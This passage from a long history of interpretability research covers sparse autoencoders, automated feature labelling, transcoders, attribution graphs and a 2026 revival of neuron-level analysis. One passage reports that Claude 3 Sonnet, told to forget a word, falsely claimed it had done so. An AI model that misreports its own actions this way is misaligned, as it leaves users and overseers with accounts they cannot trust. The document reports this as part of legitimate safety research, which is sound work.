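Suppose, for example, that a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next token, and four equally likely features, A to D, each lead to a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to A and B, the model always has to split its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the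 architecture could not produce a language model in which every neuron responds to a single feature.

They also tried several classic methods of dictionary learning before settling on the SAE, which could handle billions of vectors. The older methods could not easily do this. They worried, too, that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself can't access. An SAE has nearly the same structure as an MLP layer, so the model can probably extract whatever an SAE can.

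The team trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 most closely. In that dictionary, 168 features never activated on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 hardly ever did.

Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, then rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Unlike the raters in *Softmax Linear Units*, he saw examples from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. He scored each from 0 to 14, based on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the feature's effect on the next token. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not even guess what a typical neuron represented. A single rater from the project team is limited evidence, but the gap is very large.

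One feature responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated this feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. When the team removed the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. When they prompted the model with a list of numbers and held the feature at its maximum, the model wrote Arabic characters. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way, and the neuron whose activations matched the feature's most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

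The team also trained a second model from a different random starting point and found a feature in it whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature. The typical feature's best match in the second model had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. These results support the claim of universality in *Zoom In*, though only for two models with the same design and training data.

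A larger dictionary could split one feature into several more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing any data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The third surprised the researchers and shows that the method can find distinctions nobody thought to look for. But splitting also raises doubts about whether a model has one correct list of features. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the exact number might matter less than it seems, since a small dictionary could serve as a summary of a larger one.

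### Letting a language model write the labels

People can label 4,096 features by hand, but not millions. In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to use one language model to label the neurons of another, and both teams adopted it within months.

*Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, a July 2023 post from Cunningham's project, describes how this worked for SAE features. The researchers ran 50,000 fragments of text through the small model and found the 20 that activated a feature most. They gave five of these to GPT-4, with the activation at each token, and asked for an explanation. GPT-3.5 then received only the explanation and had to predict the feature's activations on ten other fragments, five of which activated it strongly and five of which they chose at random. The feature's score was

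score = correlation between predicted and actual activations.

The labels were often poor. Cunningham and colleagues printed the first five from one dictionary. One for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11. On average, though, SAE features in the early layers scored well above single dimensions of the residual stream and above the directions from two older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last one. Either the SAEs worked less well there, or the labelling did because GPT-4 saw only the text that activated a feature and not its effect on the output.

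Automated labelling needed a capable language model at both stages. *Network Dissection* could only choose from a fixed list of concepts. A language model can propose any description, provided it can identify what several fragments have in common, describe it, and apply the description to text it hasn't seen. Bills and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations were close to the average quality of people's. It still did poorly on patterns that depended on the previous or next token.

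A high automated score doesn't show that a feature matters to the model. Bricken and colleagues repeated their analysis on a copy of the one-layer model whose weights they had randomly shuffled to remove what it had learned. Its features had a higher median automated score than the real model's, because many of them responded to a single token and were easy to describe. Jermyn's ratings, which also took account of the features' effects on the output, were higher for the real model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar quality scores for random and trained transformers across different sizes and layers. Automated labels are useful for searching a large dictionary, but evidence that the model uses a feature has to come from changing the feature and observing the effect.

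### Thirty-four million features

In May 2024, eight months after the one-layer study, Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in March. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer and partly because they expected to find abstract features there. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

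About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were not active on any of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million active features. One person spending a minute on each would need roughly 100 working years to label them.

The features were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. Another responded to many kinds of error in computer code, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English. When the team increased this feature's activation while the model was reading correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault.

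The team also found features related to deception, flattery, secrecy and biological weapons, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from the mere existence of such features. In one experiment, they also tested how a feature affected the model's answers. When they told the model to forget a word, it claimed that it had, although it cannot do this. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they increased that feature's activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

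Feature names can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates from the published graph that text about the bridge accounts for less than 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations, so the name fits only the strongest ones. Templeton and colleagues had also seen weak activations on other landmarks, but argued that strong activations matter most because they affect the model's behaviour most.

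Another objection in the same commentary is that the method finds many features but not necessarily the ones an investigator wants. Anthropic's results support this. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. As a rule of thumb, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. The model may still represent a rare concept through a combination of more common ones, but then a search for a single feature won't find it.

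Templeton and colleagues thought Sonnet probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They estimated that finding all of them with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had. Amodei later suggested that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

In June 2024, OpenAI published a similar study, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, in which Leo Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. They dropped the penalty and kept only the largest few entries of f for each token, which avoids the shrinkage in the example above. But the SAE still missed some of what GPT-4 uses to predict text. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

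### Whether the theory had to come first

The theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* was not a technical prerequisite for sparse autoencoders, and nothing in their equations comes from it. The objective dates from the 1990s, Subramanian and colleagues had used a sparse autoencoder on word vectors by 2018, and Yun and colleagues had found interpretable directions in a transformer before the theory existed.

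Anthropic's findings on superposition clearly motivated this work, since Sharkey and his co-authors opened their report with those findings and gave them as the reason to look for such a method. The theory also gave researchers a reason to use a dictionary with more directions than the layer has dimensions, which most standard methods for finding directions can't do. Arora's group had already done this with word vectors.

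Amodei writes that superposition "blocked progress for a while", until Anthropic and others discovered in parallel that an existing technique from signal processing could help. The work of 2022 and 2023 was parallel only in a loose sense. Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report before its publication and later replicated it, and the report cited a 2022 paper by Bricken on related autoencoders. Sharkey supervised the Cunningham project. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's group with focusing on SAEs when Anthropic was still pursuing several approaches. All of them had read *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had recommended dictionary learning. The groups made progress quickly once they agreed on the problem, but their results don't count as separate discoveries. The 2021 study of BERT is much better evidence that another route existed.

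Sharkey has estimated that the interim report saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. This is a guess about his own work, but it suggests he thought others would soon have found the same method without him.

The earlier steps did supply some tools for checking the features. Bricken and colleagues worked out each feature's effect on the next token by multiplying weights along a path, as in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They used a plot from *Curve Detectors* to judge how much weak activations mattered. Cunningham and colleagues swapped features between two sentences with a method descended from the gender-bias experiments of 2020. These tools made the results more convincing, but a researcher could have trained the same SAEs without them.

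It is harder to explain why the 2021 paper did not start the wave itself. Yun and colleagues used one graphics card for two days, so the amount of compute was not the reason. The lack of automated labelling doesn't explain it either, because Conjecture took up the method before GPT-4 was available, and Jermyn's ratings showed the difference between features and neurons without automated labels. The slower search algorithm would have been a problem for millions of features, but not for a first demonstration on a small model.

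The most likely explanation is that the paper's readers did not need its method. They wanted to know what linguistic information BERT contained, and they already had other ways to find out. The people who most needed to replace neurons with something better were a small group, and in March 2021 they were only beginning to work on language models. Even in 2024, Anthropic (2024) estimated that mechanistic interpretability had about 50 full-time positions, 17 of them at Anthropic. With so few people, a useful method from a neighbouring field could easily go unused for a year or two.

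A group that had taken polysemantic neurons seriously in 2019 could have trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 that year. It would have had to label the features by hand and might have struggled with the settings, as Conjecture did. The first results of 2023 did not depend on anything much newer, but the studies of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 needed those models, large amounts of computing power, and automated labelling to search the results. The architecture barely changed between the small studies and the Sonnet one, according to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, so much of the work in those eight months was engineering.

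An SAE trained on one layer identifies the features that are active there but doesn't show how the model computed them. Cunningham and colleagues began to address this in Pythia-70M by removing features from earlier layers to see which ones a feature that predicts a closing bracket depended on. In a large model, a feature may be spread over several layers, and an SAE on the residual stream receives only the sum of what earlier layers have written. Sharkey listed the gap between features and circuits among the problems SAEs had left open. Templeton and colleagues wanted to train transcoders, which imitate an MLP's computation from input to output, but did not yet know how to handle features that several layers share.

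## 2024 to 2025: attribution graphs

When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a sparse autoencoder might show that features for "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital city" are active. The model could have worked out the state first, or it could have gone straight from Dallas to Austin and represented Texas for some unrelated reason. To tell which happened, researchers need to know which features affected which others. An attribution graph shows those effects for one prompt, with a weight on each link. Anthropic published its method for drawing these graphs in March 2025.

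### Why transcoders make links easier to calculate

Suppose researchers train one SAE on the activations before an MLP and another on the activations after it. An earlier feature can affect a later one only through the MLP's neurons, and the size of the effect depends on the neurons' other inputs. Take a ReLU neuron with the input 2a − 3b, where a and b are the activations of two earlier features. If a = 1 and b = 0, a small increase in a raises the neuron's activation by twice that amount. If a and b are both 1, the input is −1, so the neuron stays at zero and a small increase in a does nothing. The first feature's effect on the neuron therefore has a strength of 2 on one prompt and 0 on another. A real feature after an MLP may depend on thousands of such neurons.

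Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrated the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt might show that this feature activates a certain later feature. It wouldn't show whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames do so on other prompts. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer but hides how much the link mattered on any one prompt.

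Their solution was to replace the MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates it. If x is the MLP's input,

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

TC(x) = W_d z + b_d

and training minimizes

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

An SAE has almost the same equations, but it tries to reproduce its own input, while a transcoder tries to produce the MLP's output. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, enc, which determines what it responds to in the residual stream, and a decoder direction, dec, which it adds to the stream. Leaving out the normalization step, an earlier feature s contributes to a later feature t at the same token by

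contribution = z_s × (dec_s · enc_t).

The dot product stays the same on every prompt, and only the activation z_s changes. A transcoder contains a ReLU, but it acts on a feature's total input, so each feature's contribution to the next feature's input is linear.

This convenience would be of little use if transcoder features were harder to understand than SAE features. In a blind test on a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. Across three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders imitated the model at least as accurately as SAEs did at the same sparsity. The comparison slightly favoured transcoders because the group had chosen the learning rate to suit them.

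The group also tried to work out what some GPT-2 features respond to without reading any text that activated them. For one feature, the links led back to semicolons, surnames, years in the 1960s and 1970s, and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in academic citations, and the texts that activated it most confirmed this. This is a better test than explaining a feature whose meaning is already known, because the guess could have been wrong.

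### A replacement for the MLPs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a model's MLPs at once. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If xˡ is the stream at layer l, aˡ the list of feature activations there, and ŷˡ the imitation of that layer's MLP output, then

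aˡ = JumpReLU(W_eˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = W_d¹→ˡ a¹ + W_d²→ˡ a² + … + W_dˡ→ˡ aˡ.

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Much like SAE training, training here penalizes errors in ŷ at every layer and also penalizes feature activations.

This design helps with features that several layers share. When the team used a separate transcoder for each layer, one graph contained a path through seven features for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced these seven with features in the first layer. In one comparison, it shortened the average path from the prompt to the output from 3.7 links to 2.3.

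The team trained cross-layer transcoders on a small research model with 18 layers and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active at each token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

A replacement model uses the transcoder's outputs in place of the original MLP outputs and keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The team excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts can't explain each of the original's answers.

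The team therefore built a local replacement model for each prompt it studied. It ran the original model on the prompt and froze the attention weights and the scaling factors used in normalization at their values from that run. At every layer and token, it then added an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's. These error terms guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

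### From a sum to a graph

With attention and normalization frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum:

input to t = Σ_s a_s × w(s→t).

The sources s are tokens in the prompt, other active features, and the error terms. The weight w(s→t) is the sum over every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes through attention heads that copy information from one token to another. The table gives an invented example for a feature that makes the model more likely to produce "Austin".

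| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error term | | | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 4.0. If the "Texas" feature were absent, the total would fall to 2.0.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, so the team pruned it. To estimate a source's importance, it divided the absolute size of each link by the total for all links into the same target. In the example, this gives "Texas" a share of 0.5 and "Dallas" 0.125. But "Dallas" also acts through "Texas". If it supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", that route adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, for a total influence of 0.525. With A for the table of all such shares, the influence along paths of every length is

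B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The default setting kept the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically left a tenth of them.

Researchers then labelled the remaining features by hand and grouped those that played the same role. In a prompt about the invented National Digital Analytics Group, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different ways. Only the word's first letter mattered for completing the acronym, so the team treated the three features as one. The team tried several automatic ways of grouping features, but none was good enough.

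The last step was to go back to the original model, strengthen or suppress a group of features, and check whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku assigned a 98% probability to "Austin" as the completion. It might have identified Texas first, or it might have memorized an association between Dallas and Austin.

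The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas, and to a lesser extent features for the word "state", activated a group of features related to Texas. Separately, features for "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, the two groups raised the score for "Austin", both directly and through features that specifically promote that word. A weaker shortcut led from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

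The researchers tested this by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its usual activation. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku produced words that weren't capitals.

They also identified a group of features for California using a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The same procedure worked with other places.

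| New features | City in the prompt they came from | Strength | Haiku's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still mentioned Dallas, and the swap changed only the intermediate step, so a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not explain these answers. Haiku must have been able to combine a representation of a place with a request for its capital. The experiments are weaker evidence of how much each route contributes in normal use, because they pushed activations well outside their usual range. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that places other than US states needed stronger activation because their features fit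 the circuit less naturally.

Changes in the model's final answer are also better evidence than changes in the features, because the way the team intervened guaranteed that some of the direct effects on other features would agree with the graph.

In a study of rhyme, the researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, though the researchers had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only on reaching the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". In a test on 25 other poems, they activated features for a chosen word at the line break, and Haiku ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, so either Haiku doesn't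 always plan or the transcoder missed some of the features.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model computes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that people needed a few hours to understand a circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. If each attempt takes three hours, whether or not it succeeds, one useful graph takes about twelve hours of work. Auditing a model's behaviour over thousands of long conversations would be impractical at that rate.

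Freezing attention also means that the graphs show what information attention heads move between tokens, but not why the heads attend to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph showed that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not that a head had attended to it because it came after "Aunt". It therefore missed the induction mechanism, which Anthropic had explained in two-layer models in 2021, and the team acknowledged that its new method could be seen as a step backwards in this respect. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph also didn't show how Haiku had recognized the right option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

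Nobody can interpret error terms or trace them further back. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of about 22%. When the team scrambled the letters in a request for password-stealing software, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Safety investigators may most need to understand unusual inputs like this one, where a transcoder is likely to be least accurate.

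The other features can mislead too, because a transcoder may compute the right output differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by removing features one at a time from the original model on 20 prompts. The graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made identical changes to the original model and the local replacement model. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so short links in a graph are more reliable than long chains.

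Merging features across layers can hide real steps in the model's computation. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders had shown features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other in turn. If the model really does this, the simpler cross-layer graph omits it.

### Circuits before attribution graphs

Other researchers had traced circuits in several ways before March 2025. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for the parts of a model that matter for a chosen task. Their procedure worked backwards through the model, replacing activations to see which components and connections affected the result. It built on the kind of intervention Vig and colleagues had used in 2020 and needed no sparse autoencoder. It identified the important components, but a person still had to work out what they did. It also had to rerun the model for every step of the search.

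Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE features as the parts of a circuit. They trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M and measured indirect effects as Vig's group had done. To avoid a separate experiment for every feature, they estimated its effect from the slope of the output measure m:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a with changed text − a with original text).

A more accurate version averages the slope over several points between the two values. In tests of whether verbs agreed with their subjects, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison overstates how much the features alone explained, because the circuits also included error terms, and removing those from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

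Marks and colleagues also used their circuits to improve a classifier. They trained it to recognize people's professions using data in which gender always matched profession, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then inspected the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task. Its accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

In May 2024, a month before Dunefsky and colleagues' paper, Ge, Zhu and colleagues at Fudan University posted *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, which combined transcoders for MLPs with SAEs for the outputs of attention layers. They held GPT-2's attention weights fixed, which made every link linear, and traced an output back through the resulting graph. They dropped unimportant nodes during the trace so that these could not make the nodes feeding into them seem important. In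 a test on 20 examples, this worked better than pruning after the trace.

Ge and colleagues also explained attention by splitting a head's score into contributions from pairs of features. In a text that repeated the word "WebM", an induction head at the second "Web" attended to the first "M". The largest contributions to its score came from a "Web" feature at the current token paired with a feature meaning that the previous token was "Web". Their method could therefore already explain attention in a small model, which was the main gap in Anthropic's graphs of March 2025.

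These results appeared close together but were probably not independent. Dunefsky and colleagues noted that Anthropic researchers and another group had already proposed transcoders under other names but had not explored them in detail. One of those names was "predicting future activations", and Ge and colleagues used the same phrase for what their transcoders do. Dunefsky and colleagues also thanked Joshua Batson, later senior author on *Circuit Tracing*, for a discussion that inspired the group to investigate transcoders.

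Ameisen and colleagues wrote that their method of building graphs was essentially the same as Dunefsky's, extended to cross-layer transcoders. They added pruning based on the whole graph, better software for exploring the graphs, and error terms, which Marks's group had already used in its circuits. The main ideas were therefore public by June 2024, and much of the next nine months went into improving them and applying them to a commercial model.

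### What the graphs took from each earlier step

The attribution graphs depended most directly on the mathematics of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Like that paper, Anthropic's method separates where a head attends from what it copies, and multiplies weights along a path. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that the 2021 paper had also discussed an extension to MLPs that is essentially the approach they used. The method therefore required the mathematics, but not the discovery of induction heads. Most of this mathematics was not new in 2021, so another team could have derived what it needed.

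Attribution graphs drew heavily on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but depended on them less strictly. Dunefsky and colleagues wrote that transcoders were originally conceived as a variant of SAEs. Work on SAEs had shown that a sparsity penalty could produce readable features in a large model, and it had given Anthropic experience in training dictionaries with millions of features. But training a transcoder requires only the inputs and outputs of an MLP, so someone who had never seen an SAE could have tried to imitate an MLP with a wider, sparser one.

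Attribution graphs need units that people can interpret, but these don't have to come from dictionary learning. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that researchers could replace transcoder features with ordinary MLP neurons and keep the rest of the method, though transcoders did substantially better in their tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later went back to using neurons as the units of a circuit. SAEs motivated the work on attribution graphs and gave researchers practical experience, but the method did not technically require them.

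The aim of explaining a computation through its features and the links between them came from the work on vision circuits, but the calculations behind attribution graphs use none of that work's findings about curves or cars.

Attribution graphs fall short of that aim in one respect, because each graph describes a single prompt, while the weights in the car detector describe how it responds to any image. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a more general explanation in the fixed weights between transcoder features. But many of the strongest connections to a feature that promotes the names of games came from features with no clear relation to games, which the team attributed to interference between features. The weights were easier to interpret when they considered only features active on two-digit addition problems.

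The theory of superposition gave researchers a reason to replace neurons with learned features, but the method doesn't use its equations.

Computing power limited the size of the models researchers could study more than it limited whether they could try the method. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a high-end AI chip, would take about 210 hours for an open model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Ge and colleagues needed 20 hours on an older chip for each of their GPT-2 dictionaries. A university group could therefore have built a small version soon after the framework appeared in December 2021, if it had thought of training a sparse imitation of each MLP. The study of Haiku needed access to a commercial model and a much larger budget.

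The method spread quickly. In May, two months after the original papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing attribution graphs of popular open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, later published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations.

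## 2026: reading single neurons again

The attribution graphs of March 2025 used transcoder features in place of MLP neurons because most researchers believed that neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be interpretable. In 2026, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic tested this on recent language models, and all three groups found neurons much easier to interpret than the field had assumed. If they are right, the theory of superposition and sparse autoencoders addressed a smaller problem than researchers thought, and the field might have gone from transformer circuits to attribution graphs without them.

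### An unfair comparison

Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and two colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, posted *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* in January 2026. An early version had appeared in November 2025. (A different Arora led the 2016 study of word vectors.) The paper started from a flaw in earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features.

At each token, an MLP first computes its neurons' activations. It then multiplies each activation by that neuron's outgoing vector and adds up the results to get its output to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open model that the group studied, each layer's MLP has 14,336 activations, and its output has 4,096 entries. Earlier researchers had compared SAE features with the output entries. But no function like g acts on those entries separately, so by the rotation argument the comparison was with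 an arbitrary set of axes.

The group repeated the comparison on the subject-verb test that Marks and colleagues had used. Each example pairs a text such as "The parents" with a changed version, "The parent". The measure m is the score of the verb that fits the original text minus the score of the other one, here "are" minus "is". To test a circuit, the group kept the activations of its neurons and set all the others to their average values:

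faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m for the full model − m with nothing).

"With nothing" means every neuron is set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. The group also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and keeping the rest, which should bring the same fraction down to 0.

They chose neurons using 300 pairs of texts and tested them on 40 others. Using activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and with about 200 both measures were nearly perfect. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, and the group counted each one separately at every token, so these circuits are a very small part of the model.

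### How to divide the credit

Activations alone did not quite match SAE features. The group closed the remaining gap by changing how it estimated each neuron's effect. Marks and colleagues had averaged the slope of m over several points between the changed text and the original. This takes several passes through the model and can be noisy in deep networks. The Transluce group used a method called RelP instead:

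effect ≈ (a with original text − a with changed text) × ∂m/∂a,

where a is the neuron's activation and the slope comes from a copy of the model in which some parts are frozen.

The reason for freezing them lies in how Llama's neurons work. Each has two vectors of incoming weights, called gate and up, and multiplies the results:

n = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x), where SiLU(u) = u × σ(u) and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

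SiLU, defined as u · σ(u), is a smooth version of ReLU that dips slightly below zero, reaching its minimum of about −0.28 at u = −1.28. The curve is flat there, so a method based on its slope attributes nothing to the input, even though the input produced the −0.28. RelP holds σ(u) fixed at 0.22, which turns the curve into a straight line, and −1.28 × 0.22 gives back the full −0.28. It also freezes the attention weights and the normalization scaling factors, as attribution graphs do.

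The multiplication needs another rule, because multiplying each factor by its slope counts the product twice. If the factors are 3 and 4, the first gets 3 × 4 = 12 and the second gets 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 24, but their product is 12. RelP halves each share to 6. With these rules, the credit in every layer adds up to the same total, and RelP needs only one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for the group's version of the older method.

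The frozen copy is an approximation, but the group used it only to choose neurons and ran the final tests on the original model. A bad approximation could therefore have led the group to a poor circuit, but it could not have inflated that circuit's test results. Tests on two Gemma models supported the same conclusion. Another group, led by Farnoush Rezaei Jafari, developed RelP at about the same time, so this is also a case of parallel discovery.

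The links between neurons were less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the group needed about 100,000 links to reach 80% faithfulness, far more than a person could read.

### Dallas again

The group also traced how Llama answers questions about state capitals, using 50 questions like the one about Dallas that Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. They picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful, which fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with a cross-layer transcoder: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

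They then changed each group's activations. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states, and changing any other group except "state" also changed the top answer as expected. Changing just one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

The match with Anthropic's groups is striking because the model and the units were both different. But the researchers knew which groups to look for, and the 23 neurons are only 9% of those that RelP selected. The researchers acknowledged that the full circuits still contained too many neurons for a person to interpret easily and that the field needed better ways to group them. Grouping took longer with neurons, but Anthropic's team had also grouped its features by hand.

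Ameisen and colleagues had reported that transcoders did substantially better than neurons. The Transluce group replied that this test had selected neurons by the size of their activations. Nobody had tried Anthropic's method of tracing effects with neurons in place of transcoder features, so nobody knew how much the transcoders had contributed.

### The car and the cat

The Transluce study concerned language models and did not explain why neurons had looked so mixed. In October 2026, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and was by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, offered an explanation in an essay he called a working hypothesis. He argued that he and others had misread the original evidence.

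That evidence included the circuit in which a car detector connects to several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cammarata and Olah had found it in 2019, and it was the only example *Zoom In* gave of superposition in a circuit. They assumed that the network stored "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. If nothing recovers "car", spreading it across the dog neurons has no benefit, and the network does not save neurons in the way *Zoom In* proposed. He says he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

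He also concluded that the neuron that responds to cats and cars is responding to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. The circuits team had considered and rejected a shared shape as the explanation in 2020. Such an explanation is easy to propose afterwards, because almost any two sets of photographs have some shape in common. It can be tested with the method the team used for curves, by drawing the shape alone and measuring the neuron's activation.

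Cammarata's experiments with new networks are better evidence. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, which he blames on flaws in the architecture that made the later layers learn badly. When he trained a version with ordinary improvements other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The training data and network size were the same, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret.

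He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broad categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. On a simple reading of the theory of superposition, networks mix unrelated features when they run out of neurons, so the small versions should have mixed them the most. The results contradict that reading, at least for image classifiers. The toy networks of 2022 could not have behaved this way, because their features were independent and there was no broader category to learn.

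### Poles and branches

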